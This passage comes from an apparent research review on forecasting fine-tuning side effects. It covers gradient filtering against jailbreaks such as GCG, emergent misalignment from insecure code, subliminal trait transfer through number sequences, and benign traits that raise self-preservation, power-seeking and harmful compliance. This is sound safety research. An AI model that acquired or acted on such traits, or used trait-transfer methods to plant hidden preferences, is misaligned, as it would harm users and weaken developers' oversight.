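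They then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on four other versions of the data. One version was the full Tulu 3 dataset. The other three each left out 20% of it, chosen at random, by a language model that judged the safety of the text, or by He and colleagues' gradient method. The table shows how often GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string to a harmful request, succeeded against each model. Figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, and lower is better.

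| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates for ActorBreaker, an attack that works toward a harmful goal through several innocent-looking questions, but they were only 3 to 7 points lower than with the full dataset. Across six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, programming and medicine, neither Llama model nor Olmo lost more than one point on any test. All of Qwen's scores rose, but they also rose when examples were removed at random, so the choice of examples can't explain the whole gain. On a test of needless refusals, three models improved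 slightly and Olmo got 1.6 points worse.

This is good evidence for gradient similarity as a forecast. The team ranked the examples before training, using a model smaller than the four they trained and from a different family than most of them, and retraining confirmed the ranking. But the comparison with the judge somewhat favors gradient filtering, because the judge did not do best with a 20% cut. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge's best result was 35.0%, after removing 10%. Gradient filtering still did better, at 30.3%, but removing 40% brought the rate back up to 39.0%, slightly worse than no filtering.

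Reddy's team also looked at what the gradient filter removed. The judge removed about 15.5% of each of three mathematics subsets, while the filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4%, which suggests that the filter responds to something the judge does not. Among examples that solve mathematics problems with Python, failed runs with error messages were over-represented in the removed data. So were requests simply to "write a Python function". The team offers one possible explanation, that short, direct tasks teach a model to comply immediately, but describes these patterns as only suggestive.

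The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour. In one removed example, the assistant plainly refuses a criminal request. A refusal shouldn't push a model towards unsafe answers, so the score probably responds partly to subject matter, as the poor rankings in He's experiment also suggest. The loss of so many refusals might also explain why removing 40% of the data backfired.

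### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a harder test, because insecure code and malicious advice have no subject in common. Reddy's team used 6,000 insecure-code examples and 6,000 matched secure ones from Betley's team. They collected clearly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming from each of two models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, a Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights and a Mistral with 24 billion. They then scored every code example by its average gradient similarity to those answers. If the gradient view is right, insecure examples should score higher than secure ones.

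They did so when the team computed the gradients in the misaligned models. In the original models, before any training on insecure code, the result was very different:

| Model | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

A forecaster has only the "before" column, and even those figures benefited from hindsight, because the misaligned answers came from the fine-tuned models. With 6,000 examples on each side, an AUC produced by chance would usually fall within about 0.01 of 0.5, so neither figure is just noise. The gradients pointed weakly in the right direction in Qwen but in the wrong direction in Mistral, where someone choosing between the two datasets by average similarity would probably have judged the secure code more dangerous. Mistral also had by far the higher AUC after fine-tuning, so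 strong attribution results don't imply a useful forecast. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears in the gradients only once the model is misaligned.

The "after" figures also have another possible explanation. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but never on the secure ones, so their gradients might separate familiar from unfamiliar text. The misaligned answers are familiar too, because the models wrote them. Repeating the test with the same models' harmless answers would help rule this out.

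The score also depends heavily on the model that computes the gradients. When the fine-tuned Mistral processed Qwen's misaligned answers instead of its own, the AUC fell only to 0.832. When the fine-tuned Qwen processed Mistral's answers, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher. Using a larger model did not reliably raise the AUC. Among untuned Qwen2.5-Coder models, it rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, then dropped to 0.552 at 32 billion.

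This test failed even though the filtering of Tulu 3 worked with an untuned model. Reddy's team suggest that the route from insecure code to malicious advice is more indirect than the general loss of safety they measured with SafeTulu, and depends more on the particular model and its state. If so, gradient similarity is least useful for the most surprising side effects, which developers most need to forecast.

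An earlier paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), did find a clear pattern before fine-tuning. Giordani used the same untuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to compare 400 insecure-code examples with 400 from the educational version, which contains the same answers. For each example, he computed the gradient for one weight matrix near the model's output, a vector of about 26 million numbers. He then subtracted an average and computed the cosine similarity between every pair. Gradients from the same dataset tended to be similar, while those from different datasets were mostly unrelated or opposed.

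This shows that a gradient depends on the user's request as well as the answer, which is necessary if gradients are to explain why the two datasets have different side effects. But Giordani's description of the two training signals as "opposing" is too strong, because centring removes whatever two groups of gradients have in common and can make them look opposed when they are nearly the same. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so training on either would have almost the same effect. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

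The educational requests also share stock phrases, including a note that the vulnerabilities are intentional and for legitimate purposes. Gradients could separate the datasets by this wording alone, and Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could explain the separation. The comparison also didn't include gradients of harmful answers, so it could show that the datasets differ but not which of them would make a model malicious.

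Giordani argues more broadly that training on insecure code weakens a model's safety training, so that it returns to the behavior of the pretrained model, rather than teaching it malice. The evidence includes the average log-probability each model gives to toxic answers, where values closer to zero mean the answers are more likely. This was −235 for the chat model, −171 for the pretrained model and −165 for the misaligned model. However, harmless answers from Alpaca followed the same pattern, at −124, −95 and −82. Training on insecure code made both kinds of text more likely, which suggests that it weakened the chat model's trained behavior in general and not its safety in particular.

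### Which pieces of bad advice do the damage

A gradient score that fails to flag a dataset in advance may still identify the harmful examples within it. Paulo and colleagues studied this with 5,900 pieces of bad advice on each of three subjects (cars, careers and education), mainly in OLMo 3 7B. They computed gradients in the misaligned model after fine-tuning and used its own answers to 44 test questions as the target. The scores therefore attribute the misalignment to training examples after the fact, but the team checked them by retraining, with 12 runs for each selection of data.

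Training on small selections of the career advice changed the misalignment rate more than removing a fifth of it had. With only 5% of the examples, about 300, the rate was as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on which ones the team chose. They also sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential. Between these extremes, the rate mostly rose with influence, so the scores are informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

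The ranking did not depend much on the exact target. Half of the 44 test questions produced nearly the same results as the full set, and scores based on one kind of question, such as medical emergencies, also worked for others, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. This suggests the gradients reflect a fairly general tendency to misbehave. Correcting for curvature helped only a little. The examples' length and loss predicted almost nothing, so neither explains the scores.

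Part of the effect comes from how well each example teaches the intended behaviour. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice in just under 80% of cases, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. Some examples may therefore cause less misalignment because the model learns less from them. A developer who filtered by influence would lose some of the intended behaviour along with the side effect.

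The team repeated the analysis in ten Qwen and Llama models. All became misaligned, but the examples that mattered differed between models. For car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.3 to 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had much higher correlations, 0.75 to 0.85, so noise alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Filtering the data with another model's rankings still helped, though usually less than using the model's own, and rankings from a model in the same family were not clearly more useful. SafeTulu shows that gradients from one small model can be useful for several others, but for emergent misalignment a developer would do better to compute them in the model to be fine-tuned.

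Judging from the extremes, the more influential examples may be the more malicious ones. One of the most influential tells a digital marketer to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another claims that the programming language Go is only for games and recommends a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential suggests that an engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course, which is unhelpful but hardly malicious.

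Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. Their ratings for wrongness and similar qualities account for only part of the influence. This is a serious gap for forecasting, because a developer who knew what property influential examples share could look for it in new data without first producing a misaligned model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

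The most striking evidence for the gradient view is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write number sequences. After removing any reference to the preference, they fine-tuned a student model, a second copy of the original, on the sequences. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), traits can also pass through computer code and written-out reasoning, but mainly when teacher and student start as the same model.

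Cloud's team proved a theorem that accounts for this. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that one small training step on the trait shifts the teacher's weights by d. Take any output of the model on any input, however unrelated to the trait, and let J be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. To first order the teacher's output has changed by J · d, and the student's has not changed at all. Training the student to close this gap, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, moves its weights by

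student's step = η (J · d) J.

The dot product of this step with the teacher's shift is

(student's step) · d = η (J · d)²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's shift. Because that shift was a step down the slope of the trait's loss, the student's loss on the trait also falls, or at worst stays the same.

A model with two weights shows why almost any unrelated output can transmit the trait. Suppose the gradient of the trait's loss is (3, 4) and both learning rates are 0.01, so the teacher shifts by (−0.03, −0.04). An output with gradient (1, 2) then falls by 0.11, and a student that imitates this change lowers its own loss on the trait by about 0.012. An output with gradient (2, −3) rises by 0.06, and imitating that also lowers the student's loss on the trait, by about 0.004. The loss falls in both cases because the change in the teacher's output,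 J · d, enters the calculation twice, once through the teacher and once through the student, and is therefore squared. Only an output that the teacher's shift leaves unchanged, such as one with gradient (4, −3), transmits nothing. If the two models start with different weights, their output gradients differ, so the formula no longer contains a square and the student's loss on the trait is no longer guaranteed to fall.

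This result supports the gradient view. Nobody reading the numbers would forecast a preference for owls, but the direction of the effect follows from the same first-order arithmetic that underlies gradient similarity. The theorem also explains why a shared starting point matters, which a theory based on the content of the data could not easily do. However, it covers only a student that imitates a slightly altered copy of itself, and the answers in the insecure-code experiment did not come from a misaligned copy of the model. It also does not predict how strong the trait will become.

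Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's shift. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the one-step result for a network with separate outputs for two tasks. They likewise conclude that the exact symmetry breaks down over many steps, although part of the alignment survives.

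Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured gradient alignment during subliminal learning in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its 13 outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit during training, it classified digits with an average accuracy of 55.3% over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for copying and for recognising digits had a positive dot product at 78% of the training steps.

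The average cosine between the copying gradient and the digit-recognition gradient was only 0.0075. Kitkana and Arora tested whether such weak alignment could matter by reversing gradient surgery. Whenever the two gradients agreed, they removed the part of the copying gradient that pointed towards recognising digits. The student's accuracy fell to 10.1%, while it copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that gradient alignment causes the transfer in this network. Even a similarity this small, which most forecasters would treat as zero, can add up to a large side effect if it keeps the same sign for long enough.

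Subliminal learning does not strictly require shared weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences using versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differed in random initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much these students typically exceeded their own controls.

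| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because different pretraining leaves two models with different weights even if they started with the same ones. The theorem would lead us to expect the steep drop after that row. The small effects that remain need another explanation, and part of it may be how often each number appears in the teacher's sequences. When Tang and colleagues replaced those sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

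Supporters of activation similarity explain subliminal learning differently. In two open models, Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a single direction to its activations, and that the student learns a similar direction from the teacher's numbers. Undoing the student's change along the direction it learned removed more than half of its preference for the animal. The two accounts are compatible, since the team also found that the gradients of the training data have a small but consistent component along the teacher's direction.

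The activation account also gives a way to forecast which traits will pass from teacher to student. Blank's team added the direction for each of 16 animals to an untrained model and measured how strongly the model favoured that animal. This measure correlated at 0.75 with how strongly students later acquired the preference, and preferences for the four animals whose directions had no effect did not pass at all. But the forecast may not need activations. Tang's team found a similar correlation in Pythia, and it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal, which a developer can measure by asking the teacher.

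## The case for cheap experiments instead of similarity measures

In Tang's experiments on subliminal learning, one short prompt was enough to ask the teacher model for its favourite animal, and once the answer was known, the activation measure added nothing to the forecast. On the third view, which generalises from cases like this, a developer runs a small trial, tests the resulting model on every trait of interest, and assumes that the real run will have similar side effects. The developer doesn't need a theory of why traits change together.

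Hunter and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea. They brought out each of 24 traits in turn, measured how the other 23 changed, and compared about ten ways of forecasting the results.

### Measuring 24 traits against one another

The traits include some from personality psychology, such as narcissism and agreeableness, and some from AI safety, such as power-seeking and self-preservation. Each trait has 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, for a total of 3,683 test questions. A judge model first decides whether an answer gives any evidence about the trait, then grades it from 0 to 100. A badly written question could make two unrelated traits look connected, so the team also graded every reference answer on all the other traits and rewrote the questions that caused overlap.

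They brought out the traits in four ways:

- a system prompt asking for the trait;
- eight example answers placed in the prompt;
- SFT on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, with the judge's grade as the reward.

The three models were the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version, and a much larger chat model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only the two chat models accept system prompts, and the team used example answers in the prompt only with the two Qwen models.

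To measure spillover from trait A to trait B, the team compares rescaled grades on B before and after bringing out A. For a grade s, the calculation first takes

log((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)),

then averages this over the test questions for B and divides by B's standard deviation. A grade of 50 becomes 0, a grade of 90 becomes 2.15 and a grade of 99 becomes 4.19. Moving from 90 to 99 therefore counts about as much as moving from 50 to 90, which makes sense for harmful traits, where the difference between "rarely" and "never" can matter a great deal. The division puts all the traits on a common scale.

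In 24 of the 240 runs that tried to strengthen a trait, the trait barely changed, and the team excluded these runs. Several targeted traits such as agreeableness and caring about the user, which a chat model probably already shows about as strongly as the test can measure. In the successful runs, the average side effect was typically about a quarter of the size of the intended effect, and side effects tended to be larger when the intended effect was stronger.

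### What predicted the side effects of fine-tuning

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each forecast and the measured side effects of SFT. It covers all pairs of different traits in every model where the forecast was possible.

| Forecast | What it requires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same SFT on the other two models | Two fine-tuning runs | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the trait, same model | Prompts only | 0.58 |
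| Drift | SFT runs on the other traits, same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the trait, same model | One training run | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning | Descriptions of the tests | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| SFT on neutral data, same model | Three fine-tuning runs | 0.34 |
| The model's own predictions | Prompts only | 0.24 |
| Symmetry (B's effect on A) | An SFT run on each trait | 0.18 |

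The top four methods were all real experiments. The system prompt is the most practical of them because it needs no training and can be ready in minutes.

Putting eight example answers in the prompt forecast the side effects of SFT well in the pretrained Qwen model (0.67) but poorly in the chat model (0.16). The poor result in the chat model is unfortunate because developers mostly fine-tune chat models, and this is the only type of trial that can use the training data itself without training the model.

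The training method matters too. Reinforcement learning on other models gave the best forecasts of reinforcement learning's side effects (0.63), while a system prompt reached 0.52. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning would do better to run a trial with it than to rely on somebody else's SFT results.

The best result in the table saves less compute than it seems to, because the fine-tuning runs being forecast were tiny. With 50 examples in batches of eight, training either Qwen model took six or seven steps. The best forecast used runs of about the same length on other models, so it saves compute only when the other model is smaller. The result also doesn't show that a run of seven steps can forecast one of seven thousand.

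All three models also trained on the same answers, most of which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that such answers never express only one trait. If the answers meant to show cooperation were also curt, every model trained on them would become more curt, and the models would agree for that reason alone. The 0.71 is therefore weak evidence about how traits are connected inside a model, though a developer would still want to know about such a side effect because the real run will use the same data.

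### Drift, and why forecasts should subtract it

The drift forecast predicts how training on trait A will change trait B by averaging the change in B across the runs that trained the model on other traits. It would give almost the same answer for training on cooperation as for training on spitefulness. Yet it did as well as a system prompt written specifically for the trait. Many apparent connections between two traits must therefore largely reflect one trait's tendency to change under any fine-tuning, as the unstable Flipkart scores did in Krishna's experiments.

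In Qwen3.5-9B, the typical run made the model more likely to claim that it is sentient (+0.72), more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.56) and less caring towards the user (−0.99). Training on data designed to express no particular trait moved all three in the same directions, but by much less (+0.15, +0.15 and −0.34). These shifts may be smaller partly because the neutral answers did not push any trait to an extreme.

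Most of this drift pointed towards the pretrained model. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the pretrained model and the chat model. The correlation was still 0.72 after the team allowed for extreme scores having more room to move back towards the middle. Giordani's idea that narrow training wears away a chat model's earlier training fits these results well, even if it doesn't explain the worst misbehaviour after training on insecure code.

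The source of the training answers can also cause drift. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models, which were not asked to show any trait. Its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but the correlation for Nemotron (0.38) was no better than chance. A developer who plans to train on a second model's answers can therefore run the trait tests on that model first, which takes little compute.

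Suppose a fine-tuning run lowers Qwen3.5-9B's score for caring about the user by 1.10. The average run lowers it by 0.99, so only the remaining 0.11 can be attributed to that run's data. A forecast that correctly predicted the full 1.10 would mostly be predicting the drift that occurs in an average run.

Domingues and colleagues built this subtraction into their benchmark. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, they made a matched control with the same prompts but harmless answers. They fine-tuned each model on both versions with the same settings and random seed. Any difference between the two resulting models should come from the answers rather than from the subject, the format of the prompts or fine-tuning in general.

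Many of the benchmark's 3,202 questions deliberately invite a particular kind of misbehaviour, so a high score might only show that the questions work as a jailbreak. In that case the control models would have misbehaved too, but their overall susceptibility was close to zero. The benchmark also leaves out questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on insecure code isn't scored on writing malware.

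The learning rate may partly explain why drift was so small there and so large in Qwen3.5-9B. Domingues's team used 0.00001 and Hunter's team used 0.0002, which is twenty times as high. The two teams also measured different things, and a model can easily become less warm towards users without giving out dangerous information. Drift in one experiment is evidently a poor guide to drift in another, which is a good reason to train a control each time instead of subtracting a standard amount.

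### Harmless traits that raised harmful ones

Almost no one would expect some of the side effects. The table shows some of the strongest effects of harmless traits on harmful ones after SFT, averaged over the three models. Each of these effects was positive in every model.

| Trained trait | Trait that rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
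| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based (deontological) ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

A developer who screened training data for malice would have approved all of these datasets. This is a strong argument for testing a model after any fine-tuning, as Hunter and colleagues recommend.

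The results are weaker evidence that cooperation itself makes a model dangerous, because the figures include drift that occurs across fine-tuning runs. The average run made Qwen3.5-9B more compliant with harmful requests by 0.56, so much of the +0.84 for cooperation may have nothing to do with cooperation. Harmless training most often raised self-preservation, which we would also expect if fine-tuning in general tends to raise it.

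The team hoped that symmetry would make such pairs easier to find. If training for trait A affected trait B as much as training for B affected A, a developer could train one model to be spiteful, see which useful traits changed, and know which kinds of harmless training to worry about. This worked reasonably well with reinforcement learning (0.56) but mostly failed with SFT. With SFT, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12.

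Drift probably accounts for some of the failure. The measured effect of A on B includes B's drift, the measured effect of B on A includes A's drift, and there is no reason to expect the two drifts to match.

### Forecasting by reasoning alone

Asking a capable model what will happen is cheaper still. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the definitions of the traits, the test questions, the system prompts and the judge's instructions, but no results. In eight versions of the task they also gave it a written theory of how side effects arise, and in two they let it use any approach.

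The theories made little difference. The best forecasts, at 0.34 to 0.35, came from the two versions without a theory and from one based on subliminal learning. Repeating one of the versions without a theory gave results from 0.29 to 0.35, so most of the ranking is probably noise.

One theory, labelled "representation geometry", resembles the case for activation similarity. Under this theory, Claude had to assume that traits are roughly linear directions in activation space and that side effects are proportional to how closely those directions align. But Claude had no activations, so it had to guess the geometry from the descriptions of the traits. Its score therefore reflects how well it guessed, not how well measured activations would have predicted the side effects.

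The team did measure activations in the analysis described earlier, which found no opposed directions for opposed traits, but it used an older model and an older version of the traits. In the same data, the team sorted the traits into six groups by how the model's behaviour changed, and only one group, centred on empathy, showed up in the activations more clearly than chance. These measurements came from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they weren't forecasts. None of the predictors used gradients. The results therefore show that experiments forecast better than reasoning does, but not whether they forecast better than a projection difference or a gradient comparison.

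In the newer data, three groups of traits accounted for about half the variation in behaviour. One combined narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy. Another contrasted caring and agreeableness with punitiveness and spite, and the third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three groups appeared in all three models, which helps explain why one model can stand in for another.

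These groups look rather human, and one of the theories given to Claude was that side effects follow the correlations between traits in people. It reached 0.32 overall. It did well for side effects on narcissism, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests, but did not work for self-preservation, which has no close equivalent in human personality research. The theory predicted that training models to sound certain would barely change agreeableness, but it lowered agreeableness by 2.2 on average, one of the largest effects. The theory also tended to get the direction wrong for cooperation.

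The models were even worse at predicting how fine-tuning would change them, and their forecasts were not accurate enough to be useful. The team asked each model whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. Some versions of the question described the first trait, and one showed five of the training examples instead. The predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the results and got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's forecasts.

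Before releasing the results, the team invited outsiders to forecast them. Entrants could submit a full grid of predictions or a written theory, which Claude turned into predictions. The organiser, megasilverfist (2026), compared 16 entries, including the team's own, in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*. Each entry's score was the average of two Spearman correlations, one for runs that strengthened a trait and one for runs that weakened it. An uninformed forecast would have scored within about 0.05 of zero, and the highest possible score was about 0.85.

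The winner depends on how one scores missing answers. An outside entry called Quine left 672 cells of its grid blank. The organiser had meant a blank to count as a prediction of no change, but the scoring program ignored blanks. Quine came first with 0.36 under the program's rule, but fifth with 0.28 under the intended one, which put the theory based on human psychology first with 0.30. megasilverfist calls Quine the best outside entry but only debatably the best overall, since its lead was within the margin of error.

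The intended rule seems to me a fairer measure of what developers need, because a developer releases a model with all its traits, and a forecast that covers only the traits that are easy to predict can miss the one that causes trouble.

Under either rule, the lack of data mattered more than the choice of theory. When blanks were counted as zero, all 16 entries scored between 0.19 and 0.30, far below the possible 0.85.

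### Forecasting one subject from another

A trial is more useful if a weak version of a side effect can forecast a strong one. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a regularity that makes this possible in some cases. The researchers fine-tuned five chat models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs or cooking. They repeated the experiment with sycophantic answers, and varied the learning rate, amount of data, length of training and several other settings.

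The rates of unsafe advice differed widely between runs. But for any given pair of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a rate of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads, and the intercept α determines the rate on the other subject when the rate on the training subject is 50%.

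To use the line, a developer first has to calibrate it. For OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 0.82. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an earlier run with 50% unsafe medical answers had 31% unsafe sports answers. Then α = Φ⁻¹(0.31), or about −0.5. If the developer now expects a longer run to reach 80% on medicine, the forecast is

−0.5 + 0.82 · Φ⁻¹(0.80) = −0.5 + 0.82 · 0.84 = 0.19,

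and Φ(0.19) is about 58%. At 95% on medicine, the forecast for sports rises to about 80%.

The line fit some pairs of subjects very well. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, R² was 0.97 across all five models, and 14 pairs had an R² of at least 0.9. But these figures measure how well the line matches the data used to fit it. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and forecast the fifth, the median R² fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice, though it stayed at 0.94 for sycophancy. From sports to medicine, for example, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, so a line fitted to those models would have overestimated how fast OLMo's unsafe medical advice increased.

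Most of the usual precautions did not change the slope much. For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the LoRA rank or the penalty on large weights moved the slope by no more than 0.13. These precautions reduced side effects mainly by making the model learn less of the intended behaviour, which agrees with Awasthi's argument that keeping weight changes small is not enough.

Training only some of the layers had a larger effect. From medicine to do-it-yourself, the slope was 0.63 when the team trained only the three layers nearest the input, and 0.37 when they trained only the three nearest the output. The later layers gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice. For sycophancy the choice hardly mattered, because sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects either way. (Activation steering did not show the same decline with depth.)

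For a given intercept, a lower slope lowers the rate on do-it-yourself only when the rate on medicine is above 50%, because Φ⁻¹ is negative below that. Assuming an intercept of −0.5 for both sets of layers, a rate of 95% on medicine would give about 70% on do-it-yourself for the early layers and 54% for the late ones, which have the lower slope. A rate of 20% on medicine would give about 15% for the early layers and 21% for the late ones.

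The line is a forecast only when the developer can predict how strongly the model will learn the training behaviour. It is also narrower in scope than the 24-trait study. It relates unsafe advice on one subject to unsafe advice on another, and cannot be used to predict whether the same training would make a model deceptive or power-seeking.

### How the similarity camps can reply

Supporters of activation or gradient similarity can fairly object that these experiments still take a lot of training and testing. The best forecast of SFT in Hunter's study required SFT on two other models and then thousands of test questions. The drift forecast required runs on many other traits, and Mukherjee's line requires earlier runs for each pair of subjects. By comparison, Kowal's team scored 1,000 training examples by projection difference in 142 seconds.

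A system prompt avoids these drawbacks, but someone has to know what to write in it. That was easy for Hunter's team, who had chosen the traits. It would be much harder with the business-skill examples that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, because nobody had noticed that they taught dishonesty. A prompt to use good business skills might not have revealed the problem.

A trial on another model can also make harmful data look safe. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became misaligned in both runs on insecure code, so a developer who picked one of the other ten to test on could easily have judged the data safe. Paulo's team found that the most damaging pieces of bad advice differed between models. Results were much more consistent across Hunter's three models, but two of them were versions of the same Qwen model.

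The experiments also explain little. A Spearman correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half the variation in the ranking of side effects, and one of 0.58 for about a third. Even a perfect trial would show only that a dataset causes harmful side effects, not which examples to remove. Reddy's gradient filter identified the examples to remove from Tulu 3 without fine-tuning a model first. To do the same with trials, a developer would have to split the data and train on the parts.

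Some of these objections also apply to the similarity measures. A projection difference needs a named trait and earlier runs for calibration, and a gradient comparison needs examples of the harmful behaviour. A trial at least measures behaviour directly, so it can detect drift and other effects that a comparison between two traits would miss.

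## Whether the two measures differ, and which does better on the same data

The study by Hunter and colleagues does not settle whether activation similarity or gradient similarity better predicts side effects, but a few other studies have applied both to the same data. A little algebra shows that activation similarity is one factor of gradient similarity, which makes those studies' results easier to interpret.

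### How the two are related

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes an activation x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and outputs Wx. During training it also has an error signal e at every token, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each of the layer's outputs. The slope for the weight between input j and output i is eᵢ · xⱼ, so the gradient is a table of every error multiplied by every input. For one token from example a and one from example b, the dot product of the two tables simplifies to

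gradient similarity = (x_a · x_b) · (e_a · e_b).

The first factor is the similarity of the two input activations, and the second is the similarity of the two error signals.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the errors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The inputs both have length 1 and agree at 0.8, so activation similarity suggests a strong link between the examples. The errors have a dot product of −2, which makes the gradient similarity −1.6. Example a calls for a lower first output and a higher second one, while b calls for the opposite. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on a raises b's loss by 0.016. The link is real, but training on a damages b. (If b were malicious advice, a developer would welcome that.)

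Within one layer, training on one example can affect another only if the dot product of their inputs is nonzero, because otherwise the gradient similarity is zero whatever the errors are. The errors determine the direction of the effect and much of its size.

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) gives the error signal at the model's output layer as the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. For example, two training examples might ask the same question about whether two chemicals are safe to mix, with "Yes" as the answer in the first and "No" in the second. If the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the errors for "Yes" and "No" are (−0.5, 0.5) in the first example and (0.5, −0.5) in the second. The model predicts the answer from the same activation in both examples, because that activation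 depends only on the question, but the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) gives an example from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It compares gradients for the weights that represent individual words. Two texts that share a word have the same input to those weights, so only the errors can differ. For the word "not", the gradient similarity was 0.34 between two examples that used it in the same way, −0.12 between two with different labels, and −0.05 when one example used it in "not only … but", where it doesn't negate anything.

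Real examples have many tokens, so the formula adds up the products over every pair of tokens, one from each example. Most activation methods average the activations first, which loses track of which activation went with which error. For instance, a layer with one output might receive the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both of two examples, with errors of 1 and −1 in the first example and −1 and 1 in the second. The average activations are the same and the average errors are both zero, yet the gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a dot product of −2.

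Activation methods still depend on the answers, since the projection difference uses activations from the answer's tokens. A derivation by Kowal and colleagues shows which part of the gradient the projection difference captures.

### From an influence function to the projection difference

The derivation starts from Concept Influence, an influence function whose target is the model's activation along a trait direction v on some test question:

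score = −g_v · H⁻¹ g_train,

where g_v is the gradient of that activation, g_train is the gradient of the training example's loss and H is the Hessian. A positive score means that training on the example should raise the trait. (The paper drops the minus sign, but the last step below only works with it.)

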